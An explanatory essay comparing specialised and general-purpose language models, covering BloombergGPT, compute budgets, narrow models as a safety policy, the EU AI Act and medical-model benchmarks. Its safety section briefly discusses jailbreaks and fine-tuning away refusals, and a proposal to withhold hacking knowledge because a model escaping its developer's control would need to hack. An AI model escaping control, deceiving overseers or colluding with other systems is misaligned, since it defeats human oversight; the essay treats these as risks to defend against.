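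The amount of general training a specialist needs may also be small. Hassid and colleagues pretrained some of their models on 10 billion tokens of general web text before the narrow training. This was less than a thousandth of what the fully pretrained models were trained on, yet in most cases it closed 25 to 84 percent of the gap. They warn that competition mathematics and programming require little knowledge of the world, so the result may not carry over to a field like medicine or law.

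### BloombergGPT

Bloomberg, a financial data company, tested the case for specialists by building a language model for finance, but only about half of the model's training data was specialised. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of about 709 billion tokens, of which 51 percent was financial text, mainly web pages, news and company filings. The other 49 percent was general text, including program code and court opinions, which the team thought would be useful to Bloomberg's own software and legal staff. The collection had more tokens from biomedical papers than from company filings.

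The team ran short of text before it ran short of computing power. The scaling laws it followed called for about 1.1 trillion tokens for its computing budget. It didn't want to add general text that would push the financial share below half, and the archive Bloomberg's analysts had built over forty years didn't contain enough financial text to make up the difference. Training took about 53 days on 512 graphics chips and ended after 569 billion tokens, when the model had stopped improving on text held back for testing. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost at $2.67 million.

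Wu and colleagues reported that BloombergGPT beat existing models by significant margins on financial tasks and matched or beat them on general ones. They compared it with three open general-purpose models. GPT-NeoX was trained with a third as much computation as BloombergGPT, and OPT with about two-thirds as much, which may explain some of BloombergGPT's lead over them. BLOOM was trained with more than twice as much, so BloombergGPT's lead over it is better evidence that training on financial text helps. But only about a third of BLOOM's training data was in English, which may also explain some of the gap.

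OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. Later in 2023, Li, Chan and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with those published for BloombergGPT in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* GPT-4 was well ahead at judging the sentiment of financial news and at answering questions that required calculations from company reports. BloombergGPT stayed slightly ahead at picking out names of people and organisations.

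Developers have kept making finance models, but more cheaply. The FinGPT paper criticised BloombergGPT as closed, too expensive and likely to go out of date quickly, since its financial documents ended in July 2022. The FinGPT team instead adapted existing open models using fresh data from 34 sources. Fin-R1, a Chinese finance model from 2025, is a general Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, further trained on answers generated by DeepSeek-R1.

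### Breadth or budget

GPT-4's win doesn't show that breadth made the difference, because GPT-4 was probably also trained with far more compute. OpenAI has not published the figure, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 80 times BloombergGPT's 2.36 × 10²³. A finance model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 might have beaten it at finance.

The two effects can be written separately. Let S(c) be the score of a specialist trained with a small budget c, and let G(c) and G(C) be the scores of general models trained with the small budget and a large budget C. Then:

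G(C) − S(c) = [G(C) − G(c)] + [G(c) − S(c)]

The left side is the lead that customers see. The first bracket is the effect of budget, and the second is the effect of breadth. In an invented example, the large general model scores 80, the specialist 68, and a general model with the specialist's budget 60. The large general model leads the specialist by 12 points because its larger budget adds 20 and its breadth subtracts 8.

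Measuring the second bracket would require training two models of the same design and budget, one on a single field and the other on a mixture, with equal care over the quality of both collections. This would test whether general text is a better use of the budget than more text from the field. Researchers should repeat the comparison at several budgets, in case breadth only helps larger models. They should also run a version in which both models see the same amount of text from the field and the general model sees other text as well, to test whether general text helps at all. A third model, trained first on general text and then on specialised text, would represent what most companies build.

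Post-training has to match as well. Hassid and colleagues argue that developers of leading general models now collect huge sets of examples resembling the tests they want to pass, sometimes totalling hundreds of billions of tokens. A general model's lead in programming may therefore come from a lot of specialised training.

Aryabumi and colleagues trained six models in a small version of the equal-budget comparison, and the narrow model did best at programming. Zhao and colleagues' result on competitive programming suggests that adding a related subject can work better than leaving it out. Neither result suggests that breadth itself explains why general models lead, so larger budgets are probably the explanation for programming, at least at small scale.

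Larger budgets for specialised models might not change the forecast much. General models get more money partly because their developers can spread the cost over customers in every field, and partly because there is enough general text to use the budget on. Bloomberg ran short of financial text at under $3 million. With 80 times as much money, it would have had to repeat documents, generate artificial ones or make the model less specialised by adding text from other fields. Well-funded specialised models have the best prospects in fields that can produce their own training data, such as programming, where a computer can run the answer to check whether it works.

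## The case for narrow models as a safety policy

Some people would prefer narrow models even if general-purpose ones remain better in every field, because a model with less knowledge and fewer skills can do less harm, whether a criminal is using it or it is pursuing a goal nobody intended.

This policy has two versions. One keeps the general-purpose model but leaves dangerous subjects out of its training data. The other replaces it with many systems, each built for one kind of task. The two offer different protection, because a filtered general model still has a very wide range of skills, while a specialised model may contain all the dangerous knowledge in its own field.

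### Inability and refusal

Most developers try to prevent misuse by training their models, during post-training, to refuse harmful requests, such as for help growing a pathogen. The information about pathogens stays in the model's parameters, though, and users can sometimes extract it by disguising the request, which is called jailbreaking. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also fine-tune it until it stops refusing. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) thinks regulators should assume that if people can remove a safeguard from a widely available model, they will.

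If a model never learned how to grow a pathogen, a jailbreak can't extract that knowledge from it. An attacker would have to find the right documents and either train the model on them or paste them into a prompt, and someone who can do that already has much of what they wanted from the model. This is a good reason to prefer a model that lacks dangerous knowledge over one that has it but refuses to share it, provided that filtering does keep the knowledge out.

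The drawback of filtering is that it withholds knowledge from every user. A developer can train an unfiltered model to refuse strangers and offer a less restricted version to a vaccine laboratory, but a filtered model can't help the laboratory. Supporters of filtering usually answer that users like the laboratory can have a separate model.

Narrow systems should also be easier to test. Aguirre wants developers of autonomous systems to state the probability of a failure and justify the figure, as engineers do in other safety-critical industries. Suppose a company tests an invoice-reading model on 3,000 invoices picked at random from its own files and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5 percent for any p above 0.1 percent. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the model gets fewer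 than one invoice in a thousand badly wrong.

This calculation only works if the test cases resemble the real ones. The developer of a general model can't collect test cases like that, because nobody knows what its users will ask next year. The calculation is also a poor guide to the risk from attackers, who look for the one input in a million that causes a failure. Narrowness therefore makes accidents much easier to measure, but helps less with misuse. If a company makes its specialised model by fine-tuning a general one, the model will still respond to any text, so the company needs other software to make sure it receives only invoices.

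### Leaving dangerous subjects out

*On excluding dangerous information from training*, a post on an AI safety forum, proposes keeping material on hacking and biological weapons out of the training data of the most advanced models. Its examples come from cybersecurity, which the author knows better than biology. It would exclude published software vulnerabilities, techniques for exploiting them, operating systems' defences against those techniques, and attack tools. The author is less sure about excluding the source code of common targets, such as the part of Linux that handles internet traffic, and technical accounts of real attacks.

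The author expects a small classifier to find this material easily, and argues that missing a moderate amount would be acceptable because models need many examples to learn something. That may be too optimistic, given that GPT-2 learned some French from scattered quotations.

The post also argues that developers have little reason to object. Few customers need to know how to attack computers, and the subject is self-contained enough that removing it should not make the model much worse at anything else. Those with a legitimate need, such as security testers and armed forces, could train their own narrow models. The author thinks those models would be less likely to act against their developers' wishes, because they would lack other skills.

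A general model that tried to escape its developer's control would probably need to hack something. If it had not been trained on hacking, it would have to look the techniques up or invent them. The author thought models would be able to do either only after other dangers had appeared, so excluding hacking from the training data could give safety researchers more time. Software agents now routinely search the web, so looking techniques up is no longer a distant prospect. A developer who adopted the proposal today would have to restrict what the agent can read as well as what the model learns in training.

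The author doesn't claim that exclusion bears directly on the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people want). The author also says exclusion would not eliminate every risk from near-future models, or do much about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). One commenter worried that the proposal would distract people from the danger of an AI clever enough to learn hacking from scratch. The author sympathised, and said this was why the post began with the proposal's limits.

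### Curating data against deception

*Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, the final project for a course on AI alignment, applies the same idea to traits. An existing language model scores each passage in the training data from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to show an unwanted behaviour, such as deception or seeking power. Software deletes passages that score above a high threshold. The existing model rewrites passages that score between that threshold and a lower one, so that the new model still gets the information in them. The author estimates that scoring all the data for a model like GPT-3 would cost about 4.3 percent as much as training it.

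The author had no time to train a model on the curated data, so the post contains a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The author predicts that models trained on that data would be "inherently less capable of undesirable behaviors".

The inability argument is much weaker for deception than for weapons. Growing a pathogen takes specific facts and procedures, which a filter can detect. Lying takes only an idea of what the other person believes and the ability to write a false sentence, and a model can learn both from detective stories, history books and accounts of chess games. Curating the data might make a model less inclined to deceive, which researchers can test, but it's hard to see how it could make a capable model unable to deceive.

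The author recognises that curation could have drawbacks. For instance, a model that had never seen deceptive language might be worse at spotting a fraudulent email. Developers would also have to train a new base model whenever they changed their minds about which behaviours to remove, so the author presents curation as a supplement to post-training, not a replacement.

### Drexler's services

The second version of the policy, using many narrow systems instead of one general one, is older than today's language models. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued against the assumption that very advanced AI would be a single agent with its own goals. He proposed thinking of it as "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a task, such as translating text or designing a part. One service would be developing new services. The collection could eventually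 do anything a general agent could, although no single system would need to do all of it.

Drexler thinks this arrangement gives developers more ways to stay in control. They can limit the information each component receives, keep it small, train it on a focused set of material and reset its memory between jobs. They can test a vision system or a planning system separately, without wondering whether a larger agent has a reason to deceive them. They can also have several independent systems propose answers and others look for faults, which makes collusion harder. He expects competition for efficiency to help, because a component optimised for one task has no computing time to spare for anything else.

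But Drexler thinks a safe system can have broad knowledge. His example is machine translation. A good translator needs to know about sport, law and molecular biology, yet its only task is to translate text. He expected developers to give each component whatever training made it work best. A component for translating chemistry textbooks would benefit from mathematics texts. He therefore relies mainly on limiting what a system does, unlike the forum post, which relies on limiting what it knows.

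Drexler's translation example is dated because he was writing about systems trained only to translate. People can now get a translation by instructing a general-purpose model, which will do something else if the instructions change. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his overall picture still fitted reality "quite well", although language models had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated. His picture does fit AI agents that pass work between separate components, but it fits less well when the components are all copies of one general model with different prompts, because an attacker who gets past the prompt can use everything the model learned in training.

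### Aguirre's tools

Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. He wants governments to prevent the development of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He calls the alternative "Tool AI". A system can qualify by being narrow, but a broad system can also qualify if it is weak or can't act without a person.

He thinks people would lose surprisingly little by stopping there. He argues that nuclear physicists need better tools, not an artificial nuclear physicist. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than people do, and by his figures training it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He accepts that some medical advances would arrive later, and calls this a real drawback.

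His regulatory scheme sorts systems into tiers. In the table below, a safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
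| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, plus a shutdown mechanism that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Over 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre gives AlphaFold as an example of a system strong only in intelligence and GPT-4 as one strong only in generality, so both would be in tier 1. Breadth raises a model's tier when it is combined with expert skill or autonomy. A model that is expert in many fields but needs a person to act on its answers would be in tier 2, while an equally expert model for one field would stay in tier 1.

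Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. The developer of a narrow system could return to ordinary liability, which generally requires some fault, by showing that the system was designed and trained for a fixed and limited set of tasks. Systems that use little computation would have a similar exemption, but developers of specialised models may find it harder to claim, because Aguirre counts the computation for both models when a developer distils a small one from a large one.

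He doesn't insist on narrow training either. He suggests that developers with a fixed budget might spend half of it on general pretraining and half on training for one range of tasks. The resulting model would still be built on a general one.

### Joining narrow systems together

Critics can point out that narrow systems don't stay narrow when connected. Combining services for planning, programming, searching the web and running programs produces a fairly general agent. This wouldn't surprise Drexler or Aguirre, who both want people to combine systems. Aguirre expects the combination to be highly general and capable, but argues that people can still control it because they can monitor what passes between the parts and no single part comes close to full generality.

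Drexler is more worried about the connections between services. He warns that linked services could develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors", and says there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. But he argues that preventing such behaviour in a system made of stable, known parts is easier than controlling a single agent that rewrites itself. That seems right if one organisation chooses all the parts and monitors the connections, but it may not monitor them closely if checking every message slows the work.

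The reply is much less convincing for misuse, because the attacker chooses the parts. Someone planning a chemical attack could ask one model about reactions, another about suppliers and a third about ventilation systems, and no single model would be given the whole plan. Filtering helps only if every model within reach has been filtered, because one unfiltered model can supply what the others lack. The combined system has every fact that any of its models contains, plus whatever it can infer from those facts together.

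### Competition

Drexler argues that if a collection of services can do everything customers want, there is no compelling reason to build one agent that does it all. Customers pay for services such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every skill. He therefore disputes the premise that a general system is worth more than a narrow one because it can do anything a customer asks. If that premise holds, companies that build only narrow systems may lose to those that build general ones.

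Drexler does identify one kind of customer who might want such an agent, somebody who wants to make money by any available means. That goal is open-ended, and he says that agents built to pursue such goals "in the world" raise particularly difficult problems. He also mentions the criticism that building many separate components could be expensive. The 2026 cuts in the price of general models support that criticism.

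Aguirre mostly agrees with the critics about where competition leads. He proposes changing the incentives by law, with strict liability for the most dangerous combination and hard limits on computation. He thinks enforcement is feasible because only a few companies make the necessary chips. His version of the policy is the most demanding because the limits would need an agreement that includes at least the United States and China.

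Excluding a few dangerous subjects from a general model is much less demanding for developers. If the forum post is right that hardly any customers would notice, a company could do it alone without losing much business. This would be harder with programming, where customers value the skills that make a model dangerous.

### Programming is narrow and dangerous

Aguirre defines narrow AI partly by its predictable scope. A chess program may find moves no person would think of, but it will only play chess. A programming model also has one subject, yet its programs can do almost anything a computer can do, including breaking into other computers or training other AI systems. Drexler's scheme has the same problem, since he warns that people could use services for developing AI to build the dangerous agents he wants to avoid.

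Removing only the dangerous part of a model's programming knowledge is difficult. A commenter on the forum post objected that a model trained without security material would write insecure programs, and that users in a hurry would ignore any warning about this. The commenter thought it would be safer not to train the model on code at all, so that it would not appear to solve one problem while creating another.

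In reply, the author convinced the commenter that writing safe programs takes different knowledge from attacking them. Programmers need to know about common mistakes, so that material should stay in the data. They don't need to know how to exploit those mistakes, or have a list of vulnerabilities found last year. Compilers and operating systems also apply many defences automatically.

The reply works for ready-made attack methods, but a model that can find a bug in code to fix it can also find one for someone who wants to exploit it. The filter would leave that ability in place, and the better the model is at programming, the more likely it is to work out what the filter removed. The same may be true in biology, though the author admits to knowing less about that field.

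Aguirre makes an exception for cases like this, saying in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and can't act by itself. The exception is sensible, but it means a policy of preferring narrow models also needs a list of fields in which narrow models are dangerous.

### What counts as general-purpose in EU law

The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for AI systems that varies with how they are used. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

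The Act's definition sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model above the threshold may still not qualify if it lacks significant generality, and a smaller model that is general enough may qualify. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #27*).

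The models most clearly excluded from the general-purpose category are those that don't work with language. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) gives weather models as an example of those likely to be excluded, and objects that "significant generality" remains undefined. AlphaFold would presumably be excluded for the same reason.

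Specialised language models are harder to classify. BloombergGPT generates language, and its training used more than twice the threshold number of operations. If Bloomberg put this finance model on the European market today, it would initially be presumed to be general-purpose, and its good results on general tasks would make that presumption hard to dispute.

A smaller specialised model could avoid the presumption whatever it was trained on. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 1 billion parameters could train on nearly 17 trillion tokens before reaching 10²³ operations. That is almost three times as much text as was used to pretrain Olmo 3. The threshold is therefore much better at separating training runs by size than models by breadth.

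Companies that adapt an existing model have even less to worry about. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, that would mean further training on about 2 trillion, whereas Bloomberg's entire collection of financial text came to 363 billion. Nearly every fine-tuned specialised model would stay well below the limit, although the developer of the underlying general model would keep its own duties.

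### What the Code of Practice says about filtering

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. Providers have to document their models, share information about them with companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, and the Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

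The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is meant to help providers of these models comply with the EU AI Act. It is voluntary, as Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET notes. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties related to systemic risk, according to a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

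BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists "filtering and cleaning of training data" among the chapter's examples of safety measures that may be appropriate, along with changing a model's behaviour and releasing it in stages. A company can therefore use filtering as part of its case that a model is safe enough, but it can also choose other measures. The chapter doesn't cover most developers of smaller open-weight models, for whom filtering is especially appealing.

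### A medical model under EU law

A medical model can fall under the EU's rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk AI. The general-purpose rules may apply to its developer if the model is large enough and generates language. EU device law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside assessor, as most diagnostic software does. The provider must then manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of its data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

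These duties have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by other safety laws, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The classification depends on a product's intended purpose, so a diagnostic product falls under the high-risk rules whether it is built on a general model or a medical one. But a developer that sells a general chatbot, and doesn't present it as a medical product, can stay outside those rules even if people ask it about their symptoms every day. The law places more duties on a company that trains a narrow model on medical text and sells it for diagnosis, because doctors will rely on that model.

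The AI Act reduces a developer's duties mainly for using less computation or avoiding high-risk uses. A narrow model gets some advantage if it is small or doesn't generate language, because its developer avoids the duties for general-purpose models. But a developer who removes all of virology from a large general model gets no exemption for doing so, and a small model trained only on virology could fall below the computing threshold. Aguirre's proposal would reward narrowness much more directly, by reducing a developer's liability, and his virology exception would address the small virology model.

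## Medical models compared with general ones

Medicine offers the most direct evidence on whether specialised models perform better, because researchers have tested many medical models alongside general ones. Comparing a medical model with its parent, the general model it was built from, shows whether the medical training helped, but a hospital choosing a model will care more about how it compares with the best general model available. A medical model can improve a lot on its parent and still perform much worse than a larger general model.

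### Medical models and their parents

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison, *Medmarks*. They tested 61 models on 19 sets of medical tasks with answers that software can check, such as exam questions and medical calculations. They also tested a dozen of those models on open-ended tasks. They ranked models by win rate, which is roughly how often a model outscores the others. Six of the models were medical, and the table compares them with their parent models on the checkable tasks.

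| Parent | Win rate | Medical model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | MedGemma 4B | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | MedGemma 4B 1.5 | 0.376 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | MedGemma 27B | 0.502 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | AntAngelMed 100B | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.500 | Baichuan-M2 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | Baichuan-M3 | 0.598 |

Five of the six medical models beat their parents, but two of those results are weak evidence. Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering, and its parent is not, so reasoning may explain the gain. AntAngelMed's gain over its parent, Ling Flash 2.0, would almost disappear on the figures in another table in the same paper, 0.489 against 0.487. The best evidence comes from the three MedGemma models, which Google made from its general Gemma 3 models. The exception, Baichuan-M3, trailed its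 parent slightly on the checkable tasks but beat it on the open-ended ones, by 0.568 to 0.516, with other language models as graders.

Medical training also helped small models in German. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to pick 7.3 million medical documents out of a German web collection, the reverse of Rathi and Radford's removal of medical text. Doll and colleagues then continued pretraining three general models on these documents. The extra training weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, so the researchers blended each new model's parameters with those of the original. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on four sets of German medical questions rose from 59.1 to 65.3 percent. This roughly halved its gap to Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, a general model three times its size, which scored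 71.9 percent.

Doll and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of answers to medical questions. The Qwen model's win rate against the 24-billion-parameter model rose from 0.09 to 0.31. The researchers describe specialised 7B models as competitive on this basis, but the Qwen model still lost most of the comparisons.

The adapted 7B models also became wordier, and the one made from Mistral-7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 for the original model. The adapted Qwen model did not have this problem. Adapting the 24B model in the same way raised its average exam score by 3 points, but GPT-4.1-mini preferred the original model's answers. The researchers suspect that the blending method doesn't suit larger models.

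Two other studies found little or no benefit from medical training. Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues (2025), in *CareMedEval dataset*, tested models on 534 questions from exams in which French medical students assess research articles. MedGemma 27B chose exactly the right set of options on 28 percent of questions, and its general counterpart, Gemma 3 27B, on 27 percent. II-Medical-8B did so on 13 percent, and its general counterpart, Qwen3-8B, on 19 percent, which was the only statistically significant difference between a medical model and its general counterpart.

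*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a medical version of it. On 1,495 questions about the meaning of medical terms, the general model scored 76.1 percent and the medical one 74.1 percent, a gap small enough to be due to chance. On 2,990 questions about whether a word in a patient's notes was jargon that a layperson wouldn't understand, where guessing would score 50 percent, the general model scored 58.8 percent and the medical one 53.1 percent.

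UltraMedical called too many words jargon, including "tablet". It made this mistake in 367 of the 368 cases where it was wrong and the general model was right. It was also overconfident, since its high-probability answers were right less often than those probabilities implied. Keng and Sun traced much of the problem to a few parts of the network that already pushed it towards the answer "jargon" and carried more weight in UltraMedical. Adjusting the weights of the network's parts raised UltraMedical's accuracy to 56.1 percent. Keng and Sun tested only one pair of models and could not control how UltraMedical was trained, so the fault may lie in that training rather than in medical training generally.

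Medical training may add facts more reliably than it improves judgement, which would explain most of these results. Assessing a study's weaknesses, or deciding which words a patient will understand, takes more than medical facts. Baichuan-M3 is an exception, because it improved on its parent model only in the open-ended tasks.

Comparing a medical model with its general-purpose parent tests the value of extra medical training, because the medical model has had all of its parent's training plus more. Even a clear win over the parent therefore doesn't show that being narrow helps. None of these studies compared narrow and broad models trained on equal budgets, which would separate the effect of breadth from the effect of more training.

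### Medical models and the best general models

The best medical model in Medmarks, Baichuan-M3, came eighth on the checkable tasks with a win rate of 0.598. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 0.663, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.640. On the open-ended tasks, Baichuan-M3 came third, behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 and ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It has 235 billion parameters, many more than most medical models.

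Smaller medical models have lost by wider margins. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) tests whether models can use long medical histories. It uses the anonymised hospital records of 100 patients, with about 30 admissions each on average, which a language model turned into conversations between doctor and patient. It includes three questions for each admission, which implies about 8,900, and others that draw on several admissions. Some questions have no answer in the record, and the model should say so. The overall score combines accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions.

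In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma*, Xue, Quadri and colleagues (2026) showed six models photographs of 20 patients' wounds and asked 12 questions about each, such as whether the wound was infected and which dressing to use. In *MEDSYN*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 452 difficult cases from medical journals, 398 of them in English. The models had to pick the final diagnosis from four options, using the patient's history and images such as scans and microscope slides.

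| Test | Best general model | Best medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Long patient histories | GPT-5.1, 72.8% | MedGemma 27B, 38.2% |
| Wound photographs | ChatGPT, 72.5% | HuluMed, 40.0% |
| Difficult cases, in English | Claude Opus 4.5, 64.6% | HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B, 38.7% |
| Assessing research articles | GPT-4.1, 49% | MedGemma 27B, 28% |

On the difficult cases, HuatuoGPT-Vision beat its parent, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, by almost 5 points, and another medical model, Lingshu 7B, beat the same parent by 3. Both scored more than 25 points below Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model.

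Claude came second in the wound study with 62.1 percent. Xue and colleagues used the ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro subscriptions but don't give the model versions, so the result is hard to repeat. HuluMed scored above Gemma 3, which got 33.8 percent, but MedGemma 4B and 27B scored only 25.8 and 17.5 percent, so medical training didn't guarantee an advantage even over a general-purpose open model.

The general models' larger budgets probably explain much, but not all, of their lead. In MedLoCoMo, the general model Qwen3.5-4B scored 48.8 percent, well above medical models with 27 and 32 billion parameters. Qwen3.5 is a newer family than Gemma 3, from which Google made MedGemma. A medical model inherits the weaknesses of its base model, and its developers have to start again from a better base model to remove them.

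Chen, Liu and colleagues report one area, cardiology and respiratory medicine, in which medical models outperformed general ones. Three medical models averaged 64.1 percent, compared with 60.0 percent for five proprietary general models and 46.2 percent for open general models with about ten times as many parameters. They suggest that medical training teaches models links such as the one between the shape of a heart trace and electrical events in the heart.

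This result is fragile, however. The published percentages imply that the group contains only 13 cases. Out of 39 answers, the three medical models got 25 correct, and two fewer correct answers would have put their average below that of the proprietary models. Claude Opus 4.5 got 10 of the 13 cases right, the same as the two best medical models. The researchers also compared eight groups of specialties, so a small lead in one of them could easily arise by chance.

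The gap between medical and general models is much smaller among those a hospital can run on its own computers, which may be its only option if it can't send records to an outside provider. Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, had a win rate of 0.552 on the checkable tasks in Medmarks, compared with 0.559 for Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general model of similar size. On the open-ended tasks, Baichuan-M2 was ahead by 0.476 to 0.413. Such a hospital has reason to consider a medical model, but it should compare that model with the newest general model it can run rather than with the one the medical model was built from.

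### How a test can change the winner

Many of the differences in test scores between medical models and the general models they were adapted from are only a few points, and choices about how to run the test, such as the wording of the prompt, can change scores by more than that. In 2024, Jeong and colleagues found that much of the reported gain from medical adaptation disappeared when each model had a prompt tuned for it.

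Testing two models with the same prompt favours whichever model the prompt happens to suit. Suppose a medical model scores 70 with prompt A and 66 with prompt B, while its parent scores 64 with A and 71 with B. If the developers chose prompt A while working on the medical model and then used it for both, they would report a 6-point gain. If each model had its best prompt, the parent would score 1 point higher.

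Requiring every model to answer in the same format can also lower medical models' scores. In early experiments, Warner and colleagues noticed that their software marked some correct answers wrong because they were not in the requested format. Small models and medical models made this formatting error more often, so the researchers wrote a more tolerant grader. A stricter grader could have turned some of the medical models' gains into losses because of formatting alone.

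A medical model's lead also depends on what the prompt includes. Chen, Liu and colleagues repeated part of their test without the patient's history and examination findings. Lingshu's lead over its parent grew from 3.0 to about 9.5 points, because Lingshu improved a lot and its parent hardly did. The researchers think the models rely too much on text and too little on images. When they instead replaced the images with experts' written descriptions, HuatuoGPT-Vision's lead over the same parent shrank from 4.8 to 1.8 points.

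The order of the answer options can change a model's score on a multiple-choice test. Warner and colleagues ran such tests three times, shuffling the options in two of the runs. On one small test, Grok 4's best and worst scores were 11 points apart when the order changed and 2 points apart when it stayed the same. Small models tended to be more sensitive to order than large ones, which adds noise to comparisons between small medical models and the general models they were built from.

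Test leakage means that a model has seen the questions, or the texts behind them, during training. A model that can answer 60 percent of questions unaided and has memorised a random tenth of them will score 64 percent. Many of the gains attributed to medical training are about as small as that 4-point difference. Leakage could help either kind of model more, since developers of medical models collected medical text that could include old exams, while developers of large general models collected almost everything. Bonzi and colleagues warn that models may have seen their articles, which are all public, and the same could be true of the journal cases in MEDSYN. Leakage is unlikely to explain the general models' easy win on wounds, since the photographs came from the medical team's own patients.

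Comparing models of different sizes can exaggerate or reverse the apparent effect of medical training. In Medmarks, MedGemma 27B has a win rate 0.181 higher than Gemma 3 4B, but 0.140 of that difference comes from moving from the small Gemma to the large one, and 0.041 from medical training. MedGemma 4B has a win rate 0.083 lower than Gemma 3 27B, even though medical training raised the win rate at both sizes.

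Reasoning can have a similar effect. Qwen3-8B's score in Bonzi and colleagues' test rose from 19 to 35 percent when it could write out its reasoning first. This 16-point gain is more than twice the difference between Qwen3-8B and II-Medical-8B. A comparison in which only one model reasons is therefore weak evidence about the effect of medical training.

Xue and colleagues gave no model credit for hedged answers, such as a suggestion to consider a scan depending on the patient's symptoms. Such a rule can affect some models much more than others. Claude lost marks this way, often after identifying the right treatment, and so did MedGemma. Five of the 12 questions are yes-or-no and two offer three choices, so guessing on those seven alone should score about 26 percent overall. MedGemma 27B scored 17.5 percent, which must partly reflect its failure to give direct answers. Hedging may make an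 answer useless to a doctor who wants a decision, but it is a different fault from not understanding wounds.

### What exam scores leave out

An exam question usually contains the facts needed to answer it, and a multiple-choice question also contains the answer. Doctors have to find the relevant facts, notice what is missing and decide what to do next. A high exam score may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would do in a clinic. GPT-4.1 answered 79 percent of questions correctly on an existing French medical exam benchmark, but 49 percent when Bonzi and colleagues asked it to assess research articles. All the models they tested had the most trouble with questions about a study's limitations.

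A single score can hide differences in performance between the steps of diagnosis. On the English cases in MEDSYN, GPT-5.2 included the correct diagnosis in its list of possibilities 88.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.1 percent for two senior physicians working together. When choosing the final diagnosis from four options, the physicians were right 72.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 60.5 percent. A model like this could be good at suggesting conditions that a doctor has overlooked but a poor choice for making the final decision. However, GPT-5 graded the lists, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's models.

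Real patients also have histories much longer than an exam question. In MedLoCoMo, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 88.4 percent of the answerable questions about a single hospital admission but only 39.9 percent of those that required information from several. Lingshu-32B failed every question whose answer wasn't in the record, and MedGemma 27B failed about a third of them. An exam that always includes a correct option can't test for this weakness, which in a clinic could lead a model to invent a treatment the patient never had.

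Doctors use some information that the model doesn't receive. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their test left out information including the patient's medical history, laboratory results, measurements of blood flow, the smell of the wound and whether a doctor could feel bone beneath it. A hospital could supply some of this as text, but somebody would still have to examine the patient.

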